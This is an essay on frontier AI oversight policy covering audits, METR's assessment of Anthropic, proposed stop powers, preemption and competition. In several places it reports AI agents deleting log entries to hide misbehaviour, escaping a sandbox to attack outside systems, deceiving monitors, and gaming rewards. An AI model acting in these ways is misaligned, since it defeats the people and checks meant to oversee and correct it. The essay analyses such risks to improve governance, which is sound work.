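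Shared data could cause several layers of oversight to fail together. The internal controls, the checking team, the auditor and the board may all rely on the same activity logs. If an agent deletes the entry recording its actions, everyone reads the same false record, and the auditor may confirm that the logs match the board's report. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect the tools that record misbehaviour as they would any critical security system. An auditor who collected separate records, for example from the company that supplies the network, might still notice the missing entry.

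Pressure from management can also weaken several layers at once. The executives who want a model released by a certain date also set the budgets for the first two layers, usually choose the auditor, and brief the board. Even if nobody lies, staff may classify a doubtful result as minor, the checking team may postpone its test until after the release, and the auditor may accept a narrower assignment. The slow drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe can weaken all the layers in the same way.

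A company may also use one AI model for several of the checks, such as flagging suspicious activity, summarising the alerts for the checking team and drafting the report to the board. If the model does not detect a certain kind of attack, the attack will be missing from the alerts, the summary and the report. Auditors can have the same problem if they use the developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during an outside assessment, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but an auditor could guard against the problem by repeating important analyses with another developer's model.

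### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That assessment, which METR published on 5 November 2026, is a good example of what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to audit compliance or test safeguards.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and spending, staff surveys and internal documents, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back information in a few cases and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews.

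METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, as Bot Mutiny notes, so METR's estimate relies more on judgement than on measurement.

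Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident about that.

Outside readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its conclusions depended on that material. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions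 make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a poor reason to keep it from every government. On 4 December, after Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the full report, the committee's chair asked to see it in confidence and gave the company until 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would settle such disputes for the assessments it requires by letting the Commerce Department and the attorney general see a verifier's unredacted report on request. It would not give foreign governments that right.

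Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because the evidence that shows how quickly AI is speeding up research also shows competitors how to do it. This may therefore remain one of the hardest risks to audit in public.

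METR's access to Anthropic's private report was valuable because it let METR check a claim that readers of the public version could not. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

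METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One objection was that a staff survey had too few respondents and vague questions. Such public criticism is useful feedback, but Anthropic had no legal duty to respond.

### Who pays the auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers pay their auditors, but the payment could not depend on the audit's result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. These rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. A government agency could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on developers, which would remove the incentive but make the agency's competence more important.

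METR avoids the problem of payment by relying on donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it still needs access to the companies, and a company can withdraw voluntary access after a critical report. METR's record suggests that this risk has not stopped it from criticizing companies, though outsiders cannot tell which questions it never got permission to ask. A legal right of access, which Illinois and the federal bill both give auditors in some form, would help more than further rules on payment.

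The federal bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful. The bill tries to restore that reason by requiring that a verifier lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

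### Too few people who can do the work

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. If a full assessment of a developer's safeguards involved ten questions of that size, assessing the five or so very large developers twice a year would take about 2,700 person-weeks, or roughly 60 people working full-time. That would be a small staff for an accounting firm, but it is a lot of people to find in this field, because they could work on building the models instead. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

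The large accounting firms could fill part of the gap. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the Illinois law, expects developers could use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. These firms are good at checking whether people followed a written procedure, so they suit compliance audits. But they would have to hire the same scarce specialists as everyone else to judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive agent.

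A shortage of auditors also creates a common cause of failure. If one organisation audits most of the leading developers, its blind spots affect all of them, and it becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Several competing auditors would reduce this danger, though each would have fewer experienced people.

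### Audits as a ritual

Compliance audits can encourage companies to promise less. A framework with promises like "we will review alerts as appropriate" is almost impossible to violate, so a company with vague promises may get a cleaner audit report than one with ambitious ones. Regulators can limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, as the federal bill instructs the Commerce Department to do.

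Staff can also learn to prepare the documents an auditor wants without serving the audit's purpose, and the company may then treat a clean report as proof that its models are safe. A board can make the same mistake if it only waits for reports to arrive. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, but a trust or board committee adds nothing to the other layers of oversight if it never uses its powers.

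Even a routine audit that discovers nothing makes a company write down who is responsible for what, and gives investigators a signed report to check after an accident. An audit is better when part of it is a live test, which a company cannot pass just by having its paperwork in order. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Each exercise took no more than six person-weeks, less than a quarter of the time that METR spent on the acceleration study.

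## Powers to stop or restrict a model

METR and Redwood's testers found weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, but could only report them. Only someone with authority over the company can stop a model. The state offices that will receive incident reports in California, New York and Illinois have no emergency power to stop one. The European Commission has a similar power, and members of Congress have proposed several more.

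### Who could order a stop

| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Speed and duration | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Takes effect on delivery, for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown order | Homeland Security secretary | A listed incident has already happened | As soon as practicable, with no end date | Bill |
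| EU AI Act, restriction or withdrawal | European Commission | The step is necessary and appropriate | No fixed timetable | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Prior licensing | A licensing body | The developer has shown that its model is safe enough | Before training or release | Not law in the United States or the EU |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Congress, then a new agency | Nothing about any particular model | Until the agency has rules and reviews models | Bill |

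The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors are revising, has the most detailed procedure. The Office of Rep. Trahan defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". If the secretary preliminarily concludes that a model presents such a risk, the secretary can issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time. A final order requires a written finding with reasons, and each renewal requires a new finding.

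Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend individual accounts, and shut the model down. According to DW, the company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes rather than use a physical switch.

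The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security secretary order any of these steps after a "covered incident". An incident is covered if unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. It is also covered, even without any damage, if a model sabotages an order to shut it down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

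The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can hold talks with the provider first, and can fine a provider that ignores the request. But these powers concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps internal.

Licensing keeps a model off until an official approves it, whereas an emergency power lets it run until an official acts. The default under licensing is therefore "stop", as it was for the old railway signal, which fell to that position when its cable broke. The FRONTIER Act would impose a requirement that resembles a licence but isn't one. Large developers could not build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety.

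The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up to 20 years in prison (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

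Penalties like these require a precise definition of superintelligence. In the sponsors' summary, the term includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which could describe models already on sale. Crowell & Moring list other criteria from the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to enter secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July.

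Crowell & Moring also report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks whether a coding agent that improves a training program would count, and doubts that a ban would mean much without an enforceable definition. That is a fair objection to both bills, though legislators could meet it by listing specific activities.

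### Four ways an emergency order can go wrong

Leveson's four kinds of unsafe control action apply to a government's orders as well as to a lander's engines.

The first danger is that no order is ever issued. The FRONTIER Act's power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic released on 4 December, notes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer. The secretary could stop or restrict such a model only if it was derived from a larger one named in an order.

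The required harm is also very large, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A secretary could not easily have concluded from what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that harm on that scale was impending. *Congress moves at tech pace* also objects that the government would see many incidents but could act only on the largest.

The AI Kill Switch Act has lower triggers, but it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers its July test. Officials could reply that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, but they would have to argue this during an emergency. The bill could settle the question in advance by ending the exclusion as soon as a model leaves its test environment.

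A law could allow less restrictive orders on weaker evidence. Reasonable suspicion that agents had escaped a sandbox might justify cutting their network access for three days. Proof that they had escaped might justify suspending the test, and only an imminent catastrophe would justify a full shutdown. Both bills allow partial restrictions, but each requires the same finding for these as for a shutdown. The secretary should also have to answer a verifier's warning in writing, because the FRONTIER Act requires only that the verifier send it "for consideration".

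An order can also cause harm by shutting down a service people need. For example, 200 hospitals might be using a model to check prescriptions when an order arrives because the same model's agents are attacking computer networks. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop the agents and leave the hospitals connected. But the order would also cover all modified versions of the model, including any that a hospital has adapted for its own use, unless the order excludes them.

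The AI Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Neither bill makes a hospital show that its backup works. A backup from another supplier may run on the same underlying model, in which case a single government order would disable both in a common-cause failure. To test their backups, hospitals and other critical services would need to run on them for a few hours several times a year. If the switch takes 40 minutes, an hour's notice of an order would avoid a gap in the checks.

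The third danger is delay. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and verifiers 72 hours to issue a warning. The agents were in Hugging Face's live systems for about 72 hours in total. A government order is therefore too slow for an attack like that one, so the company's own staff must be able to stop the model first.

Even a willing company may not be able to stop every copy of a model quickly. OpenAI began shutting down its research model on 23 July and found the last running version six days later. To act faster, companies would need a current list of running copies and regular shutdown drills. Neither would help once a developer has published the model's weights. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It does not bind an unconnected person who downloaded the model before the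 order and runs it alone. Publishing weights is a good candidate for prior approval because no later order can undo it.

Finally, an order can end before anyone knows what went wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the matter. A provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, or on day 45 if that comes first. If the company asks immediately and the secretary takes the full 30 days:

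0 + 30 + 7 = day 37

If it waits until day 10, the same calculation gives day 47, so the 45-day limit applies. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. To keep the model off, the secretary must make the full finding in time, and the government must justify the order at the hearing. OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert just to connect its agents with the break-in. If nobody has found the cause by day 45, the government will find it harder to justify keeping the model off, which makes a restart more likely.

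The developer has most of the evidence, so before restarting a model after a serious incident, it should have to show that it has found the cause, that the repair works when engineers rerun the event, and that it will restore the model's permissions in stages. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met the first condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must state the criteria for lifting it, so a secretary could include these conditions but would still have to lift the order once the risk was no longer imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, sets no end date and no conditions for restarting, so an order could stay in force after the reason for it has gone.

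### Named people, a supervisor and two clocks

These bills deal mainly with what officials and machines can do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts with the people inside the company. It defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable for failing to use that capacity.

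This definition separates technical control (whether anyone can stop the model) from institutional control (whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly secure technical control. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June, but it lacked institutional control.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a named person for every consequential decision, including early ones such as classing an incident as minor. Before anyone acts, a written record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether the company could still reverse it. The outcome would be added later. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.

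The second is a supervisor, a team inside the company with an employee's access, money from a fund shared by the participating developers, and authority to stop a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computation
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

The person who holds this authority does not report to the chief executive. METR's staff had similar access at Anthropic but no power to stop anything. If OpenAI had had a supervisor, it might have needed permission to restart its test on 7 July, because the agents had already left their sandbox.

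Until legislators wrote the authority into law, it would rest on a contract, and a developer could withdraw when the authority was most needed. A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want supervisors to record decisions not to act, and someone else to review those decisions.

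The third measure is a pair of published clocks, one for how long a company takes to build a model and one for how long an independent team takes to check it. A separate independent body decides in advance what counts as a completed review. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished checks "review debt", and warn that the comparison between the clocks is not a safety threshold. A worked example shows why. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days and one team needs 120 days to review each, the backlog grows:

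| Day | Models built | Models reviewed | Waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 720 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,080 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still take longer than building a model, so the clocks would look the same. The more useful part of the proposal is therefore the accompanying rule, under which the company states in advance which checks it must finish before its next step.

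### Whether naming people changes decisions

A manager who stops a test immediately faces missed deadlines and annoyed colleagues, but may face no consequences for letting it continue, because the blame for an accident is shared by a committee. Naming the person who decides to continue a test reduces this imbalance.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, A the personal cost of ignoring a real one, and S the personal cost of a needless stop. A manager who thinks only of these costs will stop the test when:

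p × A > (1 − p) × S

If one alarm in 50 is real, A must be more than 49 times S. Naming people raises A. Protecting people who stop a test for no good reason lowers S, and halving S has the same effect on the ratio as doubling A. Rosenbacke and colleagues include both measures, and illustrate the second with the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production without being punished.

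The protection is probably the safer of the two. People who fear blame may hide problems, which is why aviation's reporting system promises confidentiality. They may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this danger and want reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence, not whether it turned out well. They would also keep objectors' names out of the public record.

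Naming a person to approve a restart doesn't help if that person lacks the relevant information. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage did not know about the message board, so their signatures on the restart would have recorded a mistake without preventing it. The required challenge might have done more if it had come from one of the on-call staff who knew about the board.

The evidence for all this comes from analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, but did not measure whether a named owner leads to better decisions in an AI company. They say that governance theory does not prove their measures will work, and disclose that three of the four build tools for this kind of decision review. Still, a company could try the record on its own without revealing how its models work.

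### Capability limits set in advance

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could move as safety methods improved. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models.

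The proposed yardstick is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model always gives the next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

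Perplexity has a clear advantage over the computation thresholds in current laws because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it a much better guide than computation.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家 reports these figures from the reply, where the capability score comes from Anthropic's index of benchmarks:

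| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have held back GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also warns that companies would game the measure once it had consequences. They could pretrain a model just short of the limit and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, although more capable models may be better at noticing when they are being tested. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make models less safe.

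These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI had already proposed combining it with other evaluations. A more basic problem is that OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check the figures or easily compare them with another company's. An independent tester could keep a secret collection of text and run every developer's models on it.

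For system safety, the main weakness of perplexity is that it describes only one component, the model. OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often once the company restored ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, but their pretraining loss would have been the same. Kaplan's alternatives, which come closer to covering the whole system, include testing whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, placing outside auditors in the company developing the model, and waiting before using a new model to build its successor.

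Anthropic has begun to try the last of these. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and that Dario Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Safety and security research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds short delays for safety testing reasonable. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before such research, because the public does not give a model access to a developer's research tools. A fixed wait can also end before anyone has finished checking the model, so the rule should also require a completed review.

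OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until someone has the authority to enforce the limits, each company would decide for itself whether it had passed one.

### The case against stop powers

Governments can misuse a power to stop models. An official might use it to threaten a company that criticised the government, or to favour a competitor. The June directive on foreign users led Anthropic to take two models offline, which shows that American officials can already force a withdrawal without these bills.

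The FRONTIER Act would partly limit this danger. The secretary would have to report every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still restrict models on other grounds, for example through a rule about foreign users.

The FRONTIER Act is much weaker on court review. Judges could not suspend a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company that earns $100 million a day from one model could lose $4.5 billion in 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to a federal appeals court immediately, while the order stays in force. Adding that right to the FRONTIER Act would protect companies without delaying an urgent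 stop.

An attacker who could trigger a full shutdown might disable every service that relies on the model, so a full shutdown should require approval from two authorised people. One authorised person should be able to pause a single internal test, because an attack could finish before a second person approved the pause.

The other main objection is that stopping a model means losing its benefits. OpenAI argues that AI speeds up scientific discovery and helps defend against cyberattacks. A broad order could take a model away from network defenders as well as attackers. Restrictions on particular users or tools would reduce this loss, but a pause on all advanced development would not.

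How much the objection weighs depends on the length of the stop. If a model brings $100 billion in benefits a year, 30 days without it cost about $8.2 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the pause is worth its price when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

$8.2 billion ÷ $10 trillion ≈ 0.0008

That is less than a tenth of one per cent. A year's pause would have to lower the probability by a full percentage point. These figures are invented and leave out the people who would die for lack of a treatment that AI might have found. But they show why lost benefits are a weak argument against a short stop after a serious warning and a much stronger one against an indefinite pause. Even a short stop is justified only if someone uses the time to find the cause of the warning.

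## Several governments, competing companies and liability

An order that stops one company's model leaves its competitors free to continue. The company may also have to answer to officials in California, Washington and Brussels who have not spoken to one another. A single developer cannot solve either problem by improving its own safeguards, because both problems involve several organisations.

### The dispute over preemption

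When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law wins, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. American lawyers call this preemption. Members of Congress have proposed it for AI several times, in increasingly narrow forms:

| Proposal | State laws that would give way | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | State AI laws in general | 10 years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
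| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically about developing AI models | 3 years | The sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | Under revision |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | Not yet clear | Summary published, but not the text |

The June draft drew objections from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they warned the industry would use the three-year freeze in court against other state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards.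 The draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held for three years, models could complete tasks about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as long as they can now.

The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would still let states enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children. It would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but "new" could mean either later than the federal act or additional to it. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the three existing state laws as targets, which suggests the second, broader meaning, but a court would start with the text.

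Trahan's revision would turn the federal rules into a minimum that states could exceed. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose the federal act requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 24 hours, but only if someone is hurt. The state's rule is faster but covers fewer incidents. The simplest solution is to keep both rules, since a developer can obey both.

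The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Its argument is strong for frontier models, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law that state laws could conflict with.

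But states may weaken or abandon AI legislation before any court rules on it. Colorado replaced its AI law while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, and EPIC complains that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

Congress had passed no preemption law by the end of November. Lau and colleagues report that from January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so even Trahan's version would need Republican support. State laws will therefore probably stay in force for much of 2027. States may also pass new ones, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

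The industry's main argument for preemption is cost. Broadband Breakfast cites an estimate by the trade group CCIA that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws, 131 of which passed in 2025. Only three states have frontier laws, and these mainly burden large companies. Differing state rules may be a serious burden for a small company that sells hiring software, but OpenAI can easily afford to file three similar reports.

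A single regulator would also create a common cause of failure. If Congress cut its budget, or a president told it to go easy on the industry, the states could not take over.

### Conflicting orders and missing ones

In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen in Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while their aircraft's automatic warning system instructed them to climb. They followed the controller, and the other crew followed their own warning system and also descended. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

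AI regulators could put a developer in a similar position. Suppose that the FRONTIER Act is law and that an American company's AI agents attack power stations in Ohio and Germany. The Commerce secretary orders the company to suspend all use of the model, including internal use. The European Commission's AI Office asks the company to rerun the attack in a sealed environment to find the root cause. Running the model would break the American order and risk a penalty of $10 million a day, but if the company refuses, the AI Office and the engineers who have to repair the model may never learn what went wrong.

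Preemption cannot resolve this conflict because American law does not override European law. The secretary could avoid the conflict by exempting supervised investigations, since the bill lets an order be limited to particular uses. A company can obey two orders to stop the same model, so regulators mainly need to coordinate when one requires something that another might forbid.

Companies already face some conflicting duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts. That may work for rules about personal data, but a court case would take too long to settle a conflict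 during an attack.

Regulators can also fail to act because each thinks another is dealing with the problem. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill would override state rules immediately, while its private verifiers would take years to set up. The gap between state and federal rules would be shorter for incident reporting. If Congress passed the July text on 1 March 2027, states could lose the power to enforce their reporting rules that day. Under the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days, until 28 August, to create the channel through which developers must report.

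Suppose that on 1 June a developer discovers that an agent has been deceiving its monitor, an incident serious enough to be reportable under all of these laws. Staff at California's office don't ask for a report because they think the federal government has taken over. The federal reporting channel hasn't opened yet, and federal officials assume that the states are collecting reports until it does. Nobody warns the other developers. The bill could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

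The rules for lawsuits carry a similar risk. State attorneys general who join the federal scheme could sue developers, but a state's case would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations. It could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A slow federal case could therefore delay a state's case for years.

### Competition and the limits of safe operation

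Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 how ordinary incentives push organisations towards accidents. He pictured a company's work as moving within three boundaries. The company fails financially if it crosses the first, its staff have an unacceptable workload if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, so both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, which is hard to see until someone crosses it.

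Carlucci and colleagues describe such drift inside one developer. Competition adds pressure from outside, which a careful company cannot remove by improving its own procedures. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend three months checking a model before release, and their profits in billions of dollars are:

| | B checks | B skips the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
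| **A skips the checks** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by skipping the checks, and the same is true for B. If both skip them, they earn less and create more risk than if both had checked. A fine would remove the incentive to skip only if each company expected to pay more than $3 billion, so a court would have to impose a $1 million state fine more than 3,000 times.

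By late September 2026, several AI executives had called for government regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down for a while without its rivals, but a year's delay would be far more expensive. Anthropic's warning that a lone pause would let the least careful company set the pace is therefore only partly right.

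Competing companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, criticised executives for supporting measures that he says would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write the rules. His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to delay dangerous models could also keep prices high and newcomers out. The government could avoid this problem by setting the waiting period itself, so that companies don't need to make a deal with one another.

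### International proposals

A national waiting period would not bind foreign competitors. In September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", dpa-AFX reports. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. In the declaration, the countries also indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for governments to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

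The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and the declaration commits them to little beyond a principle. The proposed institution would also suit slow dangers better than fast ones. Governments could spend weeks discussing a model that had crossed a threshold, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days.

Verification would be difficult because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, so inspectors couldn't detect the theft by measuring what remains, as they can with uranium. Computer chips are easier to count, but even the United States struggles to track them. Lau and colleagues describe a months-long Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Nvidia has since announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. An international body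 could start with similar checks at the largest data centres, though these would reveal little about how a company supervises its AI agents.

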